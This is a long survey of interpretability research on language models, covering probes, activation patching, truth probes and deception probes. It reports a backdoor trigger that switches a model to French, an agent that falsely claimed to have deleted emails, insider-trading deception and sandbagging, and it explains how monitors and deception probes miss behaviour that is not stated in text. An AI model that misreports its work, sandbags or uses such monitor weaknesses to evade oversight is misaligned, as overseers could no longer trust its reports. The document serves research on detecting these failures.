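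Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of a game, the model sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing its representation of the board still changed its moves in these late positions, so the model probably has more than one way of finding legal moves.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) described 913 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in layer 5 fairly accurately with short rules about particular squares. They then disabled the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Away from the center of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons matter for the patterns they detect, but other parts of the model contribute too.

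*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes training an Othello model further to output the board. The model often recovered only enough of the board to determine the legal moves, treating different positions with the same legal moves as alike. The editing experiments therefore show that Othello-GPT uses information about discs to choose moves, but they don't show that it relies on a complete board for every move.

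### Edits that create behavior

An edit can push an activation into a range that no real input produces. Suppose an activation t lies between −1 and 1 on every real input, and a later unit computes relu(t − 5). The unit always outputs 0 on these inputs, so it plays no part in the model's behavior. Adding 8 to t switches the unit on and changes the model's output. A researcher who tries only strong pushes could take this change as evidence that the model uses the concept. It helps to vary the strength of the push and compare its effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions.

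Baselines can go wrong in the same way. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model that switches from English to French after a secret phrase. They first hid the phrase by replacing its input vectors with random noise, then patched in activations from the intact run to see which ones restored the French. With noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar garbage in six of the ten examples they checked. They repeated the tests with common English words in place of the phrase. Most results barely changed, but patching at layer 3 now restored 47% of the effect, up from 1%.

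Patching uses values from real inputs, which might seem to keep the activations realistic. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that this can fail when the researcher patches only some directions. Their example is a network with one input x and

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃,

so that y = x. The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always 0.

A probe along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 reads x perfectly, because h₁ carries x. To patch along v, the researcher replaces the activation's component in that direction with the one from another input. If x is 1 and the other input is −1, this subtracts 1 from both h₁ and h₂. The activation becomes (0, −1, 1) and the output becomes −1, as if v carried the value of x that the network uses. But the network uses h₃, which the patch left unchanged. The patch took the value from h₁, which doesn't affect the output,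 and wrote it into the dormant entry h₂, which then changed the output. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 XL on factual recall and in GPT-2 Small on a test of pronoun-like reference. In the reference test, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Optimization found directions in an MLP layer that seemed to control the answer, but the effect largely vanished when they removed the part of each direction that later weights map to zero. They also gave a successful case, in which earlier work had already identified the components that carry the information.

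Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad. If a network spreads a variable over many entries and later weights ignore some of them, the definition can classify a reasonable explanation as an illusion. They attributed the examples in GPT-2 to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-entry network still shows that agreement between a probe and a patch is not conclusive. The dispute is about how often such agreement is misleading in practice and which test detects it.

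### Backup components

A component can matter even when removing it has little effect. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 with the sentences about Mary and John. Certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy the correct name to the output. When they disabled these heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over.

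A researcher who relied on that test alone would conclude that the original heads hardly matter. The same can happen if a researcher erases only one copy of a concept stored in two places. Removing every copy at once, as concept scrubbing tries to do, gives a fairer test. Researchers can also hold the later components at their original values, so that they can't compensate, and measure the removed component's direct contribution.

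### Why causal tests need restrictions too

Some patching experiments test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces one variable with its value from another input, translates the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. The network passes the test if its output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. The map is often a rotation, which only picks out directions in the activation.

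In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map makes the network appear to implement the algorithm. Passing the test is therefore uninformative if the map is unrestricted. In one experiment with the Mary-and-John task, their maps passed the test on 100% of cases with randomly initialized language models, which cannot do the task.

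The reason is similar to the problem with unlimited probes. Different inputs generally have different activations, so a flexible map can work like a lookup table, assigning each activation the variable values that the algorithm would have. After the replacement, the map returns an activation that the remaining layers turn into the required output. The map then performs the computation that the test attributes to the network.

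A researcher who changes the activations can therefore still see structure that the network does not have. A convincing result needs a simple map that works on inputs it was not fitted to, and the same procedure should fail on an untrained copy of the network.

### When a probe fails but the model uses the information

With the French trigger, the model uses information that a probe misses. Gaperon-8B learned during training to switch to French after nine particular Latin tokens. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to tell French text from English. The probes recognized ordinary French throughout, but they classified the triggered prompts as English from layers 17 to 26 and as French at the last layer.

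The signal was present at every layer. Replacing the last token's activation at any single layer with one from a run without the trigger eliminated the model's preference for French. Kulumba and colleagues also tested three layers using runs with common English words in place of the trigger, and this removed about 95% of the preference. The last layer's MLP was mainly responsible for turning the signal into French words.

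They suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's direction for French, but the evidence for this is thin. They fitted the probes to only 30 pairs of sentences and could not find a stable direction for French in most of the relevant layers. They also trained the probes to detect French text, whereas the trigger is a signal to write French next. A probe trained on prompts with and without the trigger might well have found it. Barez and colleagues describe a mean-difference probe that did find another hidden trigger. The failure does show that a monitor trained on one form of a concept can miss another form that controls the output.

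Othello-GPT is an earlier, milder example. The linear probes for black and white discs failed because they used the wrong labels, but the model was still using information about the discs.

A network can even store a feature along a fixed direction without making it linearly readable. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once, and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions,

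h = Σ x_j a_j,

where each a_j has length 1 and x_j is the strength of feature j. If m is larger than the number of dimensions d, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Reading feature i with its own direction gives

a_i·h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (a_i·a_j),

which is the correct value plus interference from the other active features. For random directions, each overlap a_i·a_j is typically about 1/√d. In the worst case the k interfering terms all have the same sign and add up to about k/√d, so d has to grow with k² to keep the error small.

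Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a linear decoder needs many more dimensions than a nonlinear one to recover every possible combination of active features. If k features out of m are active, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a nonlinear decoder, while any linear decoder needs at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Ignoring constants, that is about 22 times as many dimensions for 100 active features. When the number of dimensions falls between these two bounds, every feature has its own direction and a nonlinear decoder can recover them all, but any linear decoder fails on some combinations.

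These failures may be rare, because interference from many features usually cancels in part. If k features are active in d dimensions and the interference has random signs, it totals only about √(k/d), so d has to grow with k rather than k². *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for random directions. Without other noise, about 2,700 dimensions are enough to read all of 100,000 features to within 0.5 with 99% probability when 20 are active. That is well within the width of current language models. A linear probe should therefore find most features stored this way on typical inputs. It is most likely to miss them when many are active at once or when their directions overlap more than random ones would.

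## What truth probes show about knowledge and belief

Researchers build truth probes to find out what a language model takes to be true, which may differ from what it writes. Economists can measure people's beliefs through bets. Someone who would rather get a dollar if P is true than if Q is true presumably finds P more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and edit all of the model's activations.

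Some critics hold that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the goal a system is optimized for doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some areas. A model may also track the truth because this helps it predict text, but whether it does is an empirical question.

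### Probes trained on labeled statements

The most direct method is to fit a probe to statements labeled true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in 2023 with a small nonlinear network as the probe. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions, then trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. A probe that works on the sixth topic cannot be relying on the vocabulary of the other five.

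Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA-30B and added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Roughly half of the negated statements are true. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
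| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

Accuracy below 50% means that the probes tended to score negated statements as if the "not" were missing, as probes do when they learn an XOR shortcut. The last column is stronger evidence against the method, because those probes had trained on the original version of every test statement and on 550 negated statements about companies, but still got at most 60% right. Poulis and colleagues later found good transfer across negation in the middle layers of a newer model, so the failure is not inevitable.

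Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection that would remain even if probes transferred better. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most claims about economic policy. Among the remaining statements, the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would score about as well as one that detected truth, and could score better where the labels are wrong. For example, the scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true.

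Training a probe on correct labels makes it accurate about the world, but not necessarily about what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The forecaster can predict prices well by reversing the uncle's advice. The forecasts then depend entirely on that advice but are the opposite of what the uncle believes and acts on. A probe could similarly turn a model's mistaken belief into a correct label.

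### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a truth probe without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a question.

1. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", write one text x⁺ that ends in "Yes" and another, x⁻, that ends in "No".
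2. Record the activation for each text. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Fit a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimize the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second term rules out the trivial solution of outputting 0.5 for every input, which has a loss of 0.25. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

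Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give almost none. Training therefore pushes the probe toward extreme outputs even if the model is unsure, and Levinstein and Herrmann note that the outputs are not the model's degrees of belief. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher test accuracy.

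Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS got 71.2% of answers right. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompts. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggested that CCS had found knowledge in the model that did not depend on what it wrote.

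#### Why consistency does not single out knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the CCS loss equally well. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has a loss of

[h(q) − h(q)]² + min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0,

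which is the lowest possible. A second theorem shows that any CCS probe can be converted into one that classifies the questions in any other way, with the same loss (in a slightly corrected form). The theorems prove only that such probes exist as functions. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them.

Unsupervised probes can learn to detect an irrelevant feature of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues asked the language model Chinchilla-70B about the sentiment of movie reviews and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two simpler unsupervised methods classified sentiment no better than chance. The simpler methods mostly sorted the reviews by the random word. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and many of them also sorted the reviews by the random word, some with 100% accuracy.

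To track the random word, a CCS probe has to give high outputs to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana", or the reverse. Its output is then an XOR of the random word and the answer, which linear probes can often read from large models. Truth has the same form here, since an answer is true when it matches the review's sentiment.

In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues added to each prompt a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice, that the review was positive or that it was negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers caution that the probes may only have checked whether two words in the prompt matched. In another test, they left out Alice's opinion on the text in question but included examples in which she answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of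 the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about new companies, while the simpler methods were less affected.

These results point to a problem for any method based on consistency. A model can more easily predict text by many different people if it represents what those people believe. Their beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so consistency alone may not distinguish them. Probes trained with labels did well in all these experiments, but they have the labeling problems that CCS was meant to avoid.

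The consistency condition may not have contributed much to the original results. CCS agreed closely with principal component analysis, which ignores the condition. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA-30B, the loss was close to zero but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for ordinary statements and 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect negation, even though subtracting the averages should have prevented this.

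Later work has tried to repair or extend the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing other prominent features before the search, because the most prominent one left after the usual subtraction need not be knowledge. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to pairs of opposing statements, one harmful and one harmless, in 16 models. If p and q are the probe's outputs for agreeing with the two statements, and its outputs for disagreeing are 1 − p and 1 − q, their *contradiction index* is

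pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The index is high when the probe treats both statements alike. Outputs of 0.92 and 0.14 give 0.20, and outputs of 0.85 and 0.88 give 0.77. In models that had separated the statements well, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" made the scores worse, so the separation depended on negation. But a low index doesn't show that the model believes the harmless statement, because any property that reverses between the two statements, such as social acceptability, would also give a low index.

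### Truth directions and what happens when researchers push along them

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) returned to labeled data, but with statements chosen to separate truth from some other properties, such as how likely the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though it would make the sentence false. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 across the paper's statements about cities but −0.63 across the negated versions. On some datasets where truth and likelihood conflict, probes trained only to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements. Probes trained on truth must therefore detect something besides likelihood.

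They also tested whether the model uses the information the probes detect. Patching showed that activations at the end of a statement strongly affect whether the model calls it "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then added the probe direction to those activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. The test statements were about the meanings of Spanish words, a subject absent from the probes' training data. In the table, 0 means that this change had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse for true statements.

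| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
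| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions were similarly accurate on the Spanish statements, but their effects were very different, especially in the smaller model. The mean difference usually worked best, as it did in Sadeghi and Becker's later comparison of probing and steering.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret, because that direction came from nonfactual text with no truth labels and still had a large effect. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so this test could hardly tell them apart. The experiment shows that the model's answers depend on something along these directions. Repeating the intervention on negated statements, where truth and likelihood conflict, would better test whether that something is truth. Marks and Tegmark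 also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" using simple, uncontroversial statements.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the case for a single truth direction less convincing. For example, Poulis et al. and Vicidomini found reversals on negated statements. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to several assumptions behind earlier truth probes and propose a probe with more than two classes, so that a statement can also be classified as neither true nor false. However, Tiwari et al. found that a truth direction can still affect a model's answers.

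### Four requirements for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief-like state come in degrees, and the truth directions of Marks and Tegmark meet them unevenly.

*Accuracy* means that the decoded values should mostly be correct on statements the model ought to get right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Similarly, someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, though not about monetary policy. Truth directions do well by this standard, at least on simple statements.

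*Coherence* requires that a probe give a low score to the negation of "Paris is in France" if it gives the original a high score, and that rewording a statement not change its score. Scores should also be consistent when statements are combined with "and" or "or". In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions separating true from false for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then roughly perpendicular, and aligned only in later layers. The same model can therefore meet the requirement at some layers but not others.

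*Uniformity* means that one way of decoding should work across subjects. Without it, we cannot use a probe to find out what a model believes on subjects where we have no labels. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements. But "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model, and only the 70B model used a common direction.

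*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. This is harder to test than the use of grammatical information, where we know a plural subject should lead to "are", because an honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but produce different outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it then recommends a newspaper, the direction affects its decisions as well as its judgments of whether sentences are true. Marks and Tegmark tested only those judgments, so their evidence of use is strong but doesn't extend to decisions.

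To test a belief probe directly, researchers need models whose beliefs they know from another source. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built such models and concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. They must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to *misrepresent* the property. The first two correspond roughly to accuracy and use. The third is about explaining mistakes. Suppose BERT misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects this is because it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, the activation should encode the word as a verb, and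 changing it to encode a noun should correct the error.

A truth probe can be tested on statements about which the model is mistaken. If the probe reads the model's beliefs, it should get those statements wrong too, and correcting the activation should correct the model's answer. Training the probe on true labels discourages it from reading beliefs, because every reading that reflects a mistaken belief counts as an error. When the probe is right and the model is wrong, the model may have information that it fails to use, or the probe may have computed the answer from other information.

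Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation should be a separate criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for belief, because anything that assigns truth values could assign the wrong one. Yetman leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses theories on which to represent something is to carry information about it, which makes probe results directly relevant. But on Fred Dretske's definition, a state can carry the information that P only if P is true, so such a theory needs something more to allow for mistakes. Testing a probe on the model's mistakes is useful even if misrepresentation is not part of the definition, because in those cases the model's beliefs differ from the truth.

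### When the probe and the output disagree

A model that gives the wrong answer when a probe gives the right one is not necessarily lying. Kevin Liu and colleagues examined such disagreements in 2023. In many cases, the probe did better because it was better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because it gave more confident correct answers. In others, the probe and the model's output were each more accurate on different questions, and combining them improved accuracy.

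A model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.8 when it is the right answer and 0.6 when it is not. It would then always answer "Yes" and be right half the time if the right answers are balanced. A probe with its own threshold could get every answer right from the same information. The results of Burns and colleagues include a real example. Adjusting the models' answers so that "yes" and "no" were equally common raised their average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2% without using any activations. CCS reached 71.2%, so the adjustment removed about half of its advantage.

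Ding and Zhang (2026) describe a much larger disagreement between probes and model answers in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They gave eight language models 80 questions about imaginary situations that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained only on ordinary causal questions recovered the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

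The question's format explains much of the gap. Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.8% when it had to choose between two labeled arrows for the direction of cause and effect, compared with 26.3% on the plain yes-or-no question. There is therefore no need to suppose that the model was hiding anything.

Interventions gave mixed results. In a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Ding and Zhang erased a direction fitted to ordinary questions. This removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for its reversed version, while erasing a random direction had no clear effect. But moving activations along the same direction did not reliably change the answers that contradicted the prompt. Copying the whole last-token activation from a matched ordinary question corrected 57% of those answers. This is weak evidence about the hidden answer, because an activation copied so late in the network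 probably already contains the other question's answer.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels were partly confounded with question format. To address this, they wrote six sets of controlled questions, and a probe on a 14B model got all of them right. The model also answered them all correctly, so these questions support the probe but don't show a gap between the probe and the model's output. When Ding and Zhang left two of the sets out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%. The model still answered every question correctly, so trusting the probe over the output would have been a mistake there.

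Even if a truth probe works as intended, it detects whether a statement follows from the prompt. A model can work out what would be true in a story where smoking prevents cancer without believing that smoking prevents cancer.

### The argument from computational difficulty

The best argument for probes starts from the fact that a linear probe computes only one weighted sum. If a type of problem takes far more computation than that, and a probe can still read the answers to new examples from the activations, the network must have done the rest of the computation.

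This argument holds for problems that are hard enough. No single weighted sum of 20 bits gives their parity, and random features hardly help. So if a probe can read the parity from a trained network on new inputs, the network has computed it, or has done everything except a final weighted sum. Othello-GPT is a real example. Linear probes recovered the state of the board almost perfectly, and that state depends on the whole sequence of moves.

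A similar argument applies to facts. A probe tested on cities that were not in its training data cannot have learned their countries from the labels. If it still separates true from false statements about which countries they are in, and the wording doesn't reveal the answer, the information must come from the model's weights. The model then has this *knowledge* in the thin sense in which Farquhar and colleagues use the word.

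The argument fails when a simple cue is enough to tell true statements from false ones. Suppose the statements are multiplications, such as "347 × 589 = 204,383", and the false versions contain a random number instead of the product. The product must end in 3, because 7 × 9 = 63. Checking only the last digit rejects nine out of ten false versions and accepts every true one, which gives 95% accuracy on balanced data. A probe that scores 95% therefore shows only that the model can multiply single digits.

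The false equation "347 × 589 = 203,483" tests for multiplication much better than one with an obviously wrong answer. Its answer has the same last two digits as the true product, 204,383, is about the same size, and leaves the same remainder when divided by 9. If a probe can tell many such pairs apart on new numbers, and the errors vary enough to rule out other shortcuts, the model has probably carried out most of the multiplication. Many truth datasets are easier to classify with a shortcut. For example, a probe can classify "Paris is in France" as true just by detecting that the two names belong together. Adding "not" is an effective test for this shortcut because it makes the sentence false without changing the names.

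The probe can also perform the last step of a computation itself. If an activation stores a hundred numbers in separate entries, a probe can learn to classify whether their sum exceeds 5,000, although the network never added them. A test problem therefore has to remain hard even for a probe that can take a weighted sum of the activation's entries.

When the argument succeeds, it shows that the network computed the answer, but not that the model believes it. A model might compute the correct product to predict a careless student's wrong answer, just as it might represent Alice's opinion to predict her next sentence. The probe would decode the correct product whether or not the model believed it.

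This also doesn't show that the model acted on the answer. A model is more likely to use a result that is difficult to compute, as the experiments of Hermann and Lampinen suggested, because training is unlikely to produce an elaborate computation that never helps. But a computation that helped on other inputs may play no part in the current reply. To test this, a researcher could replace the stored product with the product from another problem and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

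## What deception probes show about deceptive intent

A model can give a wrong answer without trying to mislead, even if a probe finds the right answer in its activations. Deception probes are linear probes trained to detect when a model is trying to mislead. Some of them almost perfectly separate replies labeled deceptive from those labeled honest, but the labels provide little evidence of what the model was trying to do.

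### What intent would require

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. A model that deceives in this sense believes that what it conveys is false or misleading, and conveys it because of the effect it expects on the listener. It would also act differently if it expected a different effect, for example if the listener already knew the truth.

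*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is hard to judge by this definition. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to delete certain emails. It used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. The report may have been an attempt to mislead the user, or the agent may just habitually end tasks by reporting success. One way to find out would be to rerun the task and tell the agent that the user can see a log of every deletion. An agent that was trying to mislead the user should then change its report, but a habit would probably persist.

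Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to animals. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has made its owner believe it needed the toilet. But the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously skeptical, that is the more likely explanation. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues think a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog.

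We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants. We are much less sure what a language model wants, if anything. In a plain conversation, its only actions are its statements, so we have no other behavior to compare them with.

### What the labels record

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that several later studies build on. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct pairs of prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest person. After both prompts they inserted the same true statement as the model's reply, such as that the blue whale is the largest animal. They left out the last five tokens, so the statement could still have ended truthfully or falsely. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations after layer 22 of 80 to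 tell the two instructions apart.

The training label therefore records which instruction the prompt contained. The researchers point out that none of the training replies is deceptive. They hoped the difference within each pair would reflect an intention to finish the statement deceptively. It may do so in part, but attention can also carry traces of the word "dishonest" from the prompt to the reply, and the label does not distinguish these traces from an intention.

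Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, conclude that deception probes detect patterns of intent, not of content. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. But the two classes each probe separates always contain the same facts and differ only in the instruction. Changing the instruction, unlike changing the facts, therefore changes what the probe has to tell apart. Probes that detected only the wording of the instructions could produce the same result.

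Test labels have a different problem, because a judge usually assigns them by reading the reply. Smith and colleagues give several examples of replies that look deceptive but may not be. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. The prompt seems to have changed what the model took to be true, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie. In another test, the prompt said a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

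Role-play is the most common difficulty. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it described the agent's stiff posture and rush of adrenaline as a novelist would. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but the model may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise and had no more intent to deceive than an actor speaking false lines.

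### One probe in four scenarios

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on replies that Llama wrote itself. They scored each reply by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. GPT-4o labeled the replies in the first three scenarios in the table, and in the last one the labels came from the model's written reasoning.

| Scenario | Situation | Honest / deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
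| Role-play | The model plays a person with a reason to lie | 84 / 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading, report | The model has traded on inside information and reports to its manager | 669 / 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider trading, follow-up | The manager asks directly whether it knew | 24 / 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | The prompt tells the model to fail questions about dangerous science on purpose | 511 / 420 | 0.983 |

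The probes transferred impressively from a training set of simple facts, but the researchers excluded ambiguous replies and acknowledge that doing so may make the probes look better than they are.

A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of harmless replies to ordinary requests would trigger an alarm (the *false-positive rate*). The probe then caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies (its *recall*).

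However, many honest replies in the four scenarios also exceeded this threshold. The researchers suspect that the probe responds partly to whether a situation involves deception. In one role-play, an employee honestly admitted exaggerating their part in a project, and the admission scored higher than nearly all ordinary replies. In another, a student gave a false excuse for handing in work late, but the apology around the excuse scored as honest and pulled the reply's average score below the threshold.

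Recall was also sensitive to the layer used. Two layers later, it fell to almost zero in both insider-trading scenarios, although the probe still separated deceptive from honest replies reasonably well. This can happen because the alarm threshold depends on how ordinary replies score, while AUROC within a scenario does not. The researchers called probes promising but not yet good enough as a robust defense against deception.

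Even a 1% false-positive rate is high when deception is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million replies are deceptive and the monitor catches 96 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 105 is correct. The monitor could still help reviewers decide which replies to examine more closely.

### Evidence in the text

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes only on fairly blatant deception, which the model often stated in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They did not score the probes on the chain-of-thought tokens, but attention can carry information from those tokens into the reply. GPT-4o detected deception about as well as the probes did from the transcripts alone.

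*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias depend on text that reveals the behavior. Filtering out that text, such as system prompts and written reasoning, made the probes less accurate. The study also trained models to show a behavior without putting it into words. On these models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, compared with 0.89, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

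This suggests that the original 0.89 came largely from the text. It is weaker evidence that probes would miss a model that sandbags deliberately, because training may have taught these models to give wrong answers as a reflex, like the model that gives wrong answers to Alice. If so, there was no intention for a probe to find.

Other evidence comes from probes on models that only read the deceptive text. The forum post *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* describes probes trained on the activations of five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, as they read the 70B Llama's replies. For sandbagging, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out replies, even in the smallest model. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on GLM-4.7-Flash while it read transcripts written by other models. Their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from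 Gemini.

The models in these tests were not deceiving anyone, so the probes cannot have detected their intent to deceive. The probes detected something evident from the transcript, which may include its writer's deception. A reader can infer that deception from a false report and the tool output that contradicts it.

A good control for any deception probe would be to run the same transcripts through a second model and probe its activations too. If the probe on the model that wrote the transcripts does no better than the probe on the model that only read them, it gives no evidence of anything beyond what can be inferred from the text. If it does better, the writer's activations may contain something extra, although differences in size or ability between the two models could also explain the gap.

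For practical monitoring, the natural comparison for a probe is a monitor that reads text. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) evaluates probes by how much better a monitor performs with access to their scores than without. This is a stricter standard than AUROC, because a probe that flags only what the text monitor already flags does not improve the monitor.

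Smith and colleagues note that current models struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing out their reasoning. This makes text monitors useful and labels easier to assign. But if researchers count a reply as deceptive only when the model has stated its plan, they cannot tell whether a detector is picking up deception or only stated plans.

### Transfer to other kinds of deception

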